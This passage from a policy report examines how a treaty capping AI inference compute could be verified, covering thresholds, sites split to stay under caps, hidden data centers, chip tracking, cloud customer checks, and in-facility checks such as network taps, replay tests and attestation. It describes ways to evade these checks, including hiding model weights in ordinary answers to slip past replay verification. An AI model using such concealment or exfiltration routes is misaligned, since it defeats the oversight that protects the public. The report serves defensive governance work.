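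The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations was still in force in September 2026. If the threefold trend had held since the AI Act took effect in August 2024, a developer could by then have matched a 10^25-operation model from August 2024 with about a tenth as many operations. Ansari finds that neither threshold attaches any obligation to inference. His example of why this matters is a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

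Negotiators would want to lower the tier 2 line over time because each chip would support more agents. Li's figures for the world's agent capacity and 8-bit capacity imply that the number of agents per H100-equivalent grows nearly 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the 10 million hours that support 26,000 agents today would support more than 140,000 in three years. Meanwhile, the inspectorate would soon want to raise the tier 3 line to keep its workload manageable, because ordinary companies would keep adding chips. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year, and more sites would pass 10,000 H100-equivalents each year.

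### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

The CWC's simplified procedure for changing its schedules is a partial solution, but it works only if governments propose a change and agree on it.

The EU went further by letting the European Commission change the AI Act's training threshold and add new benchmarks through a "delegated act," which doesn't need full approval by Parliament (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). Parliament or the member states' Council normally has three months to object. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold is still 10^25, however, so the power to update it quickly doesn't ensure that anyone will use it.

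California's law requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, so officials must at least review them regularly.

A treaty could instead make the update automatic. It would fix the tier 2 line as a number of agents, say 2,600, and let the inspectorate convert that into chip-hours once a year, using a benchmark. At 23 agents per H100-equivalent, the declaration line is about 1 million chip-hours. If the best systems ran 46 the following year, the line would drop to 500,000 without a vote. This would handle gradual progress well, though a fivefold software gain in two months could still leave the line out of date for most of a year.

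Chip makers now compete for high benchmark scores, but a government that wanted a looser limit would prefer its own chips to look slow, so the inspectorate would have to run the tests itself, with the best software it could find. Artificial Analysis already follows some useful practices, such as keeping its test questions private and measuring again when new software comes out. A company with much better private software would still have an advantage and a reason to keep that software secret.

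The list of models needs a different method. Tier 2 could cover any model within a set distance of the best one on the agreed tests, so older models would drop out as newer ones improved. Tier 1 should depend on absolute ability, because a model that can shut down a power grid is no less dangerous when a better one appears. A model would leave tier 1 only if defenses improved enough to make its abilities harmless. The tests would need replacing regularly, since models soon get nearly everything right on old ones.

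For changes that no formula can handle, Scher and colleagues would give the decision to a small council that starts with only the United States and China and could adjust the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Fewer parties can act faster, but dozens of other countries would have to accept thresholds chosen by two rivals. A more balanced option is to let the inspectorate's technical staff propose a new threshold, which would take effect unless a large majority of the governing council objected. The CWC uses the same kind of vote for challenge inspections. Governments would probably accept this only with a limit on how much a threshold could change in one year, such as half.

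Companies would also need some time to prepare declarations. After the Novichok entries took effect, states had nearly four months to declare any undeclared facilities. Data center operators could probably manage in less time, because they already track chip-hours to bill customers.

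## Could all the places that run inference be found and counted?

A declaration list only helps if it includes the sites that belong on it. Inspectors could probably find nearly all the very large data centers, but they would miss most small ones unless the owners reported them. This is a bigger problem for an inference limit than for a training limit, because a company can divide inference among many small sites with little loss.

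### Why inference is easy to spread out

When thousands of chips train one model, each chip works on different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The chips then combine their results so they all start the next step with the same weights. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, one full exchange would be 2 terabytes and take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second line between two cities, while the calculation before it may take only a few seconds. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, and these methods are improving, but a very large training run still works best with all its chips in one place.

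Inference has no such step, because each user's request is independent of the others. A large model may need a whole rack of closely linked chips, but the rack exchanges very little data with the outside. A request of 25,000 tokens is roughly 100 kilobytes of text, which would take up the same line for about eight millionths of a second. Some training work can also be spread across sites this way. In reinforcement learning, scattered sites could generate the model's attempts and send them back as text.

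Splitting the work across sites has drawbacks. Each site needs its own power connection, maintenance staff and copy of the weights, and every extra copy makes theft more likely. The operator would also want to send each agent's requests to the same site every time, because the chips there have cached the agent's history. These are ordinary business problems, and a company that wanted to evade a limit might well accept them.

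### Twelve sites under the threshold

Suppose a treaty barred any company from using more than 100,000 H100-equivalents for inference and opened sites above 10,000 to routine inspection. A company could build twelve sites of 9,000 each, and inspectors couldn't routinely visit any of them. Together the sites would have 108,000 H100-equivalents, 8 percent over the cap, and could run about 2.5 million coding agents if the chips were GB300s.

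The illustrative list in the previous section would require a short form for each site, but the forms might not reveal a company's total capacity. If the form asked only for a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, a company with twelve sites could answer honestly and have any total from 12,000 to 120,000. It could also build 120 sites of 900 H100-equivalents, each too small to require a declaration.

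Thresholds therefore have to apply to each operator's total capacity. For example, a company that controls more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in total might have to declare the exact size of every site above 100 and open all of those sites to inspection. The twelve sites would then be on the list, as would the 120. To keep its sites off the list, the company would have to spread its chips over nearly 1,100 of them.

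The CWC offers little guidance on this because it doesn't limit how much of an ordinary chemical a company can make. A company may make as much thiodiglycol as it can sell. Splitting production across sites could help it avoid some inspections, but there is no production limit for it to break. The nearest parallel is the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, which applies to a country's total.

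A company could respond by putting each site in the name of a different subsidiary or front company. The treaty would have to define the operator as whoever decides what the chips run, regardless of who legally owns the site. Inspectors would need contracts and payment records to identify the operator, which is harder than counting chips.

### Escape, acquisition and hidden capacity

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under a system of control. They divide the job into three sub-problems:

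- preventing escape, which means stopping a monitored site from breaking the rules
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that are outside the system

They sorted the measures from eight proposals for AI agreements under these headings. The proposals focused mostly on escape, with measures such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and re-running declared work.

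Koopmanschap and Barten then considered how each sub-problem would change as the number of chips needed for a violation fell. They expect escape and acquisition to remain manageable, partly because both have a last resort. Inspectors can cut the power to a monitored building, and governments can halt the production of new chips, since only a handful of factories make them. Inspectors can't cut the power to a site they haven't found, and smaller sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more ordinary buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think the detection of hidden capacity will fail first. If acquisition were fully under control, though, inspectors would need to search only once, when the agreement began.

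Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's counts to show the size of the search. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house about 3 million (15 percent) and the companies that own 15.7 million. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but the total is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) puts sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents.

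A determined search could find more than the 15 percent. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites that it could confirm from public sources, and it had no power to demand records. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the 4.5 million could also be traced, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

They use that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. For inference, the total hidden capacity matters more than the size of the largest cluster. Ten thousand hidden sites of 100 H100-equivalents each could answer requests almost as well as one site of a million, though they would be nearly useless for training one huge model. At the benchmark rates in the previous section, a million H100-equivalents could run from 1.4 million coding agents, on older H200 chips, to 23 million, on GB300s. So an agreement that capped a country's inference at a few million H100-equivalents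 would be hard to verify, since the unexplained stock could be a large fraction of the cap.

The type of limit changes how much a small hidden site matters. One undeclared site of 1,000 H100-equivalents would add only 1 percent to the capacity of a company capped at 100,000. Under a model limit, a single hidden rack would matter, and Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that finding one from outside is unlikely.

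### What satellites and power records reveal

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so data centers need cooling equipment, which is the main clue to them in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

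The clue disappears below that size. The comparison comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who took their data center counts from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
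| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10-megawatt floor comes from one test. Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it, which used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than any public study. But the twelve sites in the example, at about 9 megawatts each, would be just below the range where anyone has publicly shown the method to work.

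Electricity records are a useful second source, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use far more power than an ordinary building would. Analysts would look for a high load that barely changes between day and night, but many other customers also have one, such as smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines (the US government has identified 137 of these mines). Inference that serves the public may be even harder to pick out, since its load can fall at night as an office's does. The method also needs the local electricity company's cooperation, and operators that generate all their own power don't appear in its records.

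Internet traffic is no better a guide to where inference runs. Epoch AI's estimate for GB200 racks implies that a site of 9,000 H100-equivalents would generate about 20 million tokens a second, or about 0.6 gigabits a second as text. Incoming requests would add perhaps 5 gigabits a second, and the total would be a small part of what one modern optical fiber can carry. Agents doing research inside the site would send even less.

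All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to defeat each method, such as putting the data center underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water or building it inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that active concealment would make it impossible to rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

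People may be the best source of information on hidden sites, as they were in Syria. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewarding insiders, as the US securities regulator does. It paid $83 million to whistleblowers who revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. Rewards would work especially well against a company that splits its inference among many sites. A company with 120 secret sites would need electricians, technicians and landlords for each, and any of those people could report it. Rewards would be much less effective in a country where the government runs the sites and can imprison anyone who talks.

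### Counting chips from the factory onward

An inspectorate could avoid much of this searching by tracking chips from the factories, because the supply chain is unusually narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the specialized packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the fast memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to Epoch AI, chips from five suppliers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power.

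The CWC's nearest equivalent is its comparison of exporters' and importers' reports on scheduled chemicals, which works badly. In 2023, the reports did not match for 70 percent of the larger transfers. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives a similar figure for 2019, 581 out of 817, or 71 percent.

These discrepancies are too large to be rounding errors. A transfer counts as a discrepancy only if one country reports an amount above the declaration threshold and the other reports nothing, or if their figures differ by more than the threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. If Britain reports selling 100 tonnes of phosgene to Spain, the OPCW would count a Spanish figure of 80 tonnes as a match and 60 tonnes as a discrepancy.

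When two governments' figures disagree, the OPCW asks them to explain and provides a form for the reply. But the declarations are "aggregate national data", so a government has to work back from an annual total to individual shipments. The chemical itself may be impossible to trace, because one tonne of phosgene is the same as any other and a buyer may have mixed it, used it or sold it before anyone asks.

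Chips should be much easier to reconcile because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number. Suppose a manufacturer ships 10,000 chips to a server maker, which sells them to a data center, and the data center declares 9,960. An inspectorate that receives the serial numbers at every stage knows which 40 chips are missing and who had them last. It can also put their numbers on a watch list and notice if one of the chips turns up for repair years later.

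Annual totals would be almost as confusing for chips as for chemicals. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million would have been in operation if chips take a quarter of a year to go from sale to use. The gap of 4 million is about as large as the whole stock that Epoch AI couldn't assign to a named company. It may be entirely legitimate, because chip makers often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, which may be months before the chips reach a working data center. The inspectorate would therefore need a record of each transfer as well as the totals.

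Serial numbers would still leave three gaps. The most serious is the millions of existing chips, which nobody tracked this way when they were sold. An agreement would have to begin with a global inventory based on sales records, repair records and declarations. Baker and colleagues note that when a nuclear facility's records are ambiguous, the International Atomic Energy Agency's usual response in some cases is to have the facility's physical inventory taken again, which is slow and expensive. Doing the same for AI chips would mean opening server racks all over the world.

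Smuggling creates another gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips from its figures for China, so some chips it credits to other owners may be in China. Tracking chips from now on would make smuggling riskier but wouldn't recover those already smuggled.

The last gap is domestic production. China makes its own AI chips, so an agreement that tracked only chips made in Taiwan would miss the supply that an American negotiator would worry about most. Chinese negotiators would have the same worry about new factories in the United States. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting chip factories to count what they produce, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory couldn't make frontier chips for now, because the plants are too large and complex. But they don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's tracking, which is probably the hardest part politically.

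A chip's location could also be checked remotely. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. That can show that a chip is probably still in Japan, but not which building it is in. An operator could also keep a chip off the internet, and the only warning would be the lack of replies. Wasil and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how well some of these hardware methods would work in practice. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so inspectors could read the chips' serial numbers until these methods are ready.

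### Rented chips and foreign buildings

A register of chip owners wouldn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This makes counting easier, but these companies rent much of that capacity to others, and Epoch AI's figures list rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly appear in a register of owners, although they are among the companies an inference limit would be written for.

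The twelve-site trick is even easier with rented chips. A company could rent 9,000 H100-equivalents from each of twelve cloud providers without building anything. All the chips would be in declared buildings, with traceable serial numbers and honest owners, but the company would still be 8 percent over the cap. It would have many providers to choose from. Besides the largest cloud companies, there are "neoclouds," newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data center capacity in use, and Epoch AI says there are at least dozens of other neoclouds.

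Location causes a further problem because the CWC makes each government responsible for the plants on its own territory. Suppose an American cloud company builds a data center in Brazil and rents it to a Chinese developer. If the treaty limits each country's inference, the work could count toward Brazil's total, America's or China's. Counting it toward China's best fits the purpose of a limit, because the Chinese developer decides what runs. But only Brazil can let inspectors into the building. A sensible rule would have the host country declare the building and its chips, and the user's home country report the hours of use. The inspectorate could then compare the two reports and, if they disagreed, would know which contract to ask for.

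That comparison works only if Brazil has joined. Nearly every country belongs to the CWC, so chemicals rarely leave the system, although the OPCW reports that seven members declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members for 2023. An AI agreement might begin with two members or ten. Companies could then move their inference to a country that had not signed, where land and electricity might also be cheaper. The members could forbid their companies to rent or build AI capacity in any country that doesn't accept inspections. If the members included the main chip-making countries, they would also have some leverage, because nearly all the advanced chips in such a country would have come from suppliers in member states.

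### Laptops and gaming PCs

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors from their analysis, and an inference treaty would almost certainly have to exclude them too. Hundreds of millions of people own a device that can run some kind of AI model, and no inspectorate could register all those devices.

For now, this exemption would leave out little of what negotiators fear. A model file of 2 terabytes would fill more than 60 high-end gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Those cards would have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token, over connections far slower than those inside a data center rack. But a small model with 30 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and runs on a single card.

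Koopmanschap and Barten expect the computing needed for a given level of ability to keep falling, while hardware improves and more of the work becomes possible on consumer devices. A model that would belong on a restricted list today may run on a desktop computer in a few years. Chip counting could not address this, so the remaining option would be to keep the weights of such models from being published or stolen. The CWC's 100-gram allowance for laboratories leaves a similar gap, but sarin cannot be copied and sent electronically, as model weights can.

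### Asking who the customer is

Sandia National Laboratories' *TESI User Guide v2* (2024) traces customer checks in the chemical trade to the 1990s, when investigations in Iraq and Japan found that governments and terrorist groups had used front companies to buy ingredients for chemical and biological weapons. The industry responded by encouraging sellers to find out who was buying and why, a practice banks call "know your customer."

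The OPCW launched its own *Indicative Guidelines on Know Your Customer (KYC) in the Chemical Supply Chain* at its annual conference in late November 2026. A workshop in Nairobi had discussed the draft in February 2025, and OPCW's *Strengthening chemical security* (2025) reports that a senior Kenyan security official there wanted governments to understand who makes the chemicals, who moves them and what the end product is. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reports that the guidelines are meant to help companies identify risks and spot suspicious orders before they supply a chemical, which online sales and complicated supply chains have made harder. As the word "indicative" suggests, they are advice to companies and not a new treaty obligation.

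Two of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include customer checks by companies that rent out computing. A cloud company might ask who really owns the customer, where the payment comes from, what kind of work the customer will run and whether it would resell the capacity. The company should ask further questions if a new firm with three employees and no product orders 9,000 H100-equivalents.

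The checks should work better for computing than for chemicals in one respect, because a cloud company could still act on a false answer it discovered months after the sale. It keeps the chips in its own building, knows how many hours the customer has used and can end the service within minutes. A chemical seller doesn't know what happens to a drum of thiodiglycol once it leaves the warehouse.

But no single provider could catch a company that rents from twelve of them, because each would see only a customer with 9,000 H100-equivalents, well below the cap. Each provider would therefore have to report its large customers and their real owners to a national authority, which would add the contracts together, much as the British government adds up the small quantities of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that companies report. National authorities would also have to exchange these figures, because the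 twelve providers might be in twelve countries. Cloud companies would object, with some reason, that their competitors would want a list of who rents how much computing.

Front companies would remain a problem. If twelve firms with different directors each rented from one provider, their names alone would not show that they were connected. Investigators would have to notice that the same bank account paid all twelve bills, or that the same model was running at every site. Financial regulators already do the first kind of work by requiring banks to report suspicious payments. A company that owns its chips has no provider to ask it questions, so the remaining checks would be the chip register and whatever inspectors can learn inside the building.

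## What could an inspector establish inside a data center?

Inspectors at a data center would want to know how many AI chips it has, whether the chips run inference or training, which models they run, and how much. They could count the chips with existing methods. The other questions concern what the machines did before the inspectors came, so answering them depends on recording equipment installed in advance. Researchers have tested several pieces of that equipment since late 2025, mostly on small models or single machines.

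### Counting the chips

Suppose an operator declares 50,000 H100-equivalents, all Nvidia GB200s. By Epoch AI's conversion, that is about 275 racks of 72 chips, or 19,800 chips. Inspectors could count the racks in a day, and follow the power cables and cooling pipes to look for rooms the operator hadn't shown them.

Checking serial numbers takes longer, because technicians have to slide out the trays that hold the chips. Software can also read the numbers, but the operator controls it. Inspectors would therefore check a random sample of chips. If 1 percent of the chips were missing or had the wrong number, a sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent, chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 chips were wrong, the chance would fall to about 26 percent.

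For some companies, a chip count would be enough to verify compliance. Under the hypothetical volume limit of five billion H100-equivalent hours a year, a company with fewer than about 570,000 H100-equivalents couldn't exceed the limit even if it ran them all nonstop.

The chip count also has to stay accurate between visits. Inspectors could leave cameras and put seals on the racks, so that anyone who added or removed a chip would have to break a seal. Repairs would complicate this. If one chip in twenty needed replacing each year, technicians would break seals about 19 times a week, and inspectors would have to check each repair against the serial numbers. Tamper-proof server enclosures would offer stronger protection, but Baker and colleagues list them among the things that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

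### Inference or training?

Larger companies would have to show which of their hours were inference. Electricity is the easiest thing to measure. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* points out that the power and cooling of a huge data center show whether its chips are switched on, but it is harder to tell what the chips are doing. In a big training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in sync, so the site's power use tends to rise and fall with each step, and huge amounts of data flow between racks. The inference workload varies with the number of users and moves much less data between racks.

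Software can use such patterns to sort jobs into training and inference, which is known as workload classification. The results are only a rough guide. An operator that expected the test could change the pattern, for example by running extra work to smooth out its power use. Reinforcement learning also fits neither category neatly, because it mixes the two.

Another approach is to arrange the data center so that it can't train a large model. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a way to do this without having to look at the content of the traffic. The design divides the chips into "pods" and limits each pod's outside traffic to a rate that is enough for inference but too low for frontier training. A router sends each request to a random pod, which makes it harder to spread a training run over several pods.

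A rough calculation suggests that a limit on the data entering and leaving each rack could allow inference while hindering training that spans racks. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack can answer about 400 requests a second, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. As text, that is about 13 megabytes a second coming in and less than 2 going out, so a limit of 20 megabytes a second would leave some room. At that rate, each 2-terabyte exchange in training a trillion-weight model would take 28 hours. Developers have compressed such exchanges more than a hundredfold in some training runs, so the limit would greatly slow this kind of training without quite ruling it out.

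*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a test of whether all of a data center's work consists of independent pieces. Inference can be split this way because each answer depends only on a fixed model file and one conversation, while each step of frontier training depends on all the steps before it. A data center that passed the test would have shown that it wasn't training a frontier model. The researchers argue that the test would also catch training methods designed to fool it.

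Both ideas were designed to allow inference and prevent training. An inference limit reverses the problem, because an operator close to its limit would want to pass off inference as training. A pod with a slow outside link can't do much except inference, but a cluster built for training can also serve users, and an inspector couldn't tell from its wiring whether it had. The simplest rule might be to count every chip-hour as inference unless the operator can prove otherwise. That would put the burden of proof on the company, which has the records, but inspectors would still need a way to check claims about training, and the methods for that are much less developed.

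### Fixing the record in advance

Data centers send most of their data through optical fibers. A network tap splits off some of the light, giving a second device a copy of everything that passes. Instead of storing the copy, the device can put it through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string called a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and any change to the data almost certainly gives a different one. Nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the data.

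The inspectors would keep the fingerprints and the operator would keep the data. This is called a commitment, because the operator can't alter the data later without the inspectors noticing, even though they haven't read it. If the inspectors ask about a particular hour, the operator has to produce data that matches the fingerprints.

The choice of function matters because an ordinary checksum, the kind that computers use to detect accidental errors, is easy to fool. In an example from the engineering firm Amodo Design, someone changes a payment of 1,000 to 9,000 and keeps the checksum the same by altering six characters of padding. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* therefore tested stronger functions on a link that carries 400 gigabits a second, using one server with a 32-core processor. Two families of functions kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but none kept up with the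 smallest packets, of 64 bytes, which can arrive at almost 600 million a second. At 16 bytes per fingerprint and 1,500 bytes per packet, one busy link would produce about 45 terabytes of fingerprints a day, so the device would have to combine them into fewer, larger units to limit storage.

The easiest place for taps is on the links between the data center and the outside world. The scheme in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) is limited to providing raw evidence of what the chips were used for. It doesn't decide which workloads are allowed or look for undeclared chips. Tapping the links between racks is harder, because they carry far more data. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, engineers don't yet know whether the light would need amplifying after the split. (Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI,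 an AI safety group.)

A tap on a data center's external network links can't show what the chips did between receiving data and sending it. For example, a thousand AI agents could do research inside the building for a week and send out one page of results.

### Which model is running?

A replay check could establish which model produced a recorded answer. Suppose an operator says that it runs only a permitted model, and the inspectors choose one of last month's requests at random. The request might have about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer, the average in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The operator gives the text to a trusted computer, which confirms that it matches the fingerprint from the tap. The computer then loads the declared weights and runs all 6,000 tokens through the model at once. This is often three to five times as fast as normal answering, because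 the computer doesn't have to write the answer one token at a time.

The computer now knows, for each position in the answer, which token the declared model would have chosen. Models usually choose with some randomness, but software generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed, so a computer with the same seed can repeat the same choices. The model gives each possible token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total:

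zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the gap between the total for the computer's choice and the total for the operator's token. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. If the computer's choice has a total of 12.41 and the operator's token has 12.40, the gap of 0.01 is probably harmless. If the operator's token has only 9.00, something is probably wrong. The inspectors average the gaps over many tokens and compare the average with the range that honest operators produce.

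#### Why honest runs differ

In an honest run, more than 98 percent of tokens match exactly, which leaves up to a dozen mismatches in a 600-token answer. These come from rounding, because chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip kept only three significant digits and had to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

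The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests the chips are processing at the same time. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times, with the randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. If one token changes early in an answer, the model writes different text from there on. A replay check avoids this because the computer follows the operator's actual answer instead of writing its own.

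#### What the test catches

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, the largest with 30 billion weights, on about a million tokens for each of nine setups. They had tampered with the model in some setups. In one form of tampering, they stored each weight in only 4 bits, which makes a model cheaper to run and slightly worse. The test distinguished this from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, so one answer of average length would be enough to detect it. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

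These results allow for a false alarm on 1 percent of honest batches. If inspectors checked 1,000 honest batches, they would get about 10 false alarms and have to check those again with more tokens.

The test works best if the trusted computer has the same chips and software as the operator's. When the researchers mixed chip types, the basic version of the test missed two of the smallest changes to the 30-billion-weight model, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Other ways of averaging the gaps did much better on such cases.

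Fingerprints of the model's internal calculations are a faster test. In the most favorable cases, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit change. But the operator has to save some extra data with each answer. The fingerprints also show only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

Companies have ordinary reasons to want such tests. Some businesses that serve the open model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on a rough measure of tool use, and a bug at Anthropic degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it. Under a treaty, honest mistakes like these can also cause an operator to fail a replay check.

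#### The remaining gap

A test that tolerates some mismatches can miss a small amount of cheating. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how a thief who controlled a server could hide a model's weights in ordinary-looking answers. They tested a replay-based defense on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 12 tokens in a 600-token answer could each be any of three tokens without raising suspicion. The answer could then carry about 19 hidden bits. At that rate, smuggling out a 2-terabyte model would take more than 800 billion answers. But a million answers could carry about 2.4 megabytes, enough for a long report by undeclared research agents.

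Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that inspectors don't have to tolerate any mismatches. With standard inference software, the same input gave results identical to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how the software divided the work among chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests the chips processed together, called the batch size

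Two chips of the same type gave identical results, but Kimi-K2-Thinking's results varied from run to run because the software let several processors add to the same total in whatever order they finished. The batch size is the only item on the list that changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so that inspectors wouldn't need the operator's type of chip. It matched the results of Nvidia chips exactly on a model with 4 billion weights. The program doesn't yet handle "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type, but Cankaya expects the program could be extended to handle them. It also covers only inference on Nvidia chips.

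#### How many answers to check

Inspectors need to replay only a small random sample of the operator's records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that falsifies one in 1,000. Checking 32,000 gives the same chance of catching an operator that falsifies one in 10,000. The size of the data center doesn't matter, as long as it has far more records than the inspectors check.

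For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya calculates that replaying 3,200 average answers would take about a day on three server processors, or on at least 30 if they also have to imitate the chips' rounding. To reduce the computing each check needs, *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a scheme in which the operator commits to the model's intermediate results. The scheme adds less than 1 percent to the operator's computing, and checking takes about 0.1 percent.

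A replay check identifies the exact file that produced an answer, so it would also detect an operator running a further-trained version of a listed model under the old name. The check wouldn't show whether the declared model is allowed, so inspectors would have to test what the model can do.

### Asking the chip

Chips can also produce evidence about themselves through attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of its software and signs it with the key. An inspector can check the signature remotely to learn which software a particular chip started with. With additional software, the same method could cover the model file.

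Nvidia's recent AI chips include this as part of a feature called confidential computing, which also protects data from the machine's owner. Its commercial purpose is to let customers rent computers without trusting the cloud company. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Tencent already offer rented machines with similar protections, and that several proposals for AI verification rely on them.

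Attestation would be far less intrusive than replay, since it needs neither users' text nor a second computer with a copy of the weights. Its weak point is the signing key. China would have to trust a signature from an American company's chip, and the United States would have to trust one from a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but that it faces severe security problems and operators might have to replace insecure chips. The attestation features also need more scrutiny. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) produced several security findings, which were reported to Nvidia.

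### How much did it run?

Once replay checks have confirmed the records, inspectors can add up the tokens and convert them into chip time. Suppose a rack can produce 400,000 tokens a second and the records show an average of 300,000. A quarter of the rack's time is then unexplained, and a power meter might help account for it. If the rack used less power for part of each day, it was probably idle during that time. If it ran at full power throughout, the operator would need to explain the missing time.

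It is hard for inspectors to know how much work a rack could have done, because new software can multiply a chip's output within weeks. An operator whose private software ran twice as fast as the inspectors thought possible could finish the declared work in half the time and use the other half for something else, and the accounts would still balance. Baker and colleagues say that working out how efficiently a given cluster could run a given workload, and how much power that would take, is an unsolved research problem.

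Exact replay would help an inspector check an operator's claimed batch size, because rounding errors depend on the software and the batch size. If an operator claimed that its chips processed 8 requests at a time but they really processed 64, the replayed numbers would usually differ slightly from the originals. Some newer software gives the same result for any batch size, which removes this evidence. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require operators to use software whose results vary with batch size.

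#### Proving that memory is empty

A machine might also hold a second, undeclared model. A memory proof rules this out, at least for a moment, by making the operator fill the memory with other data.

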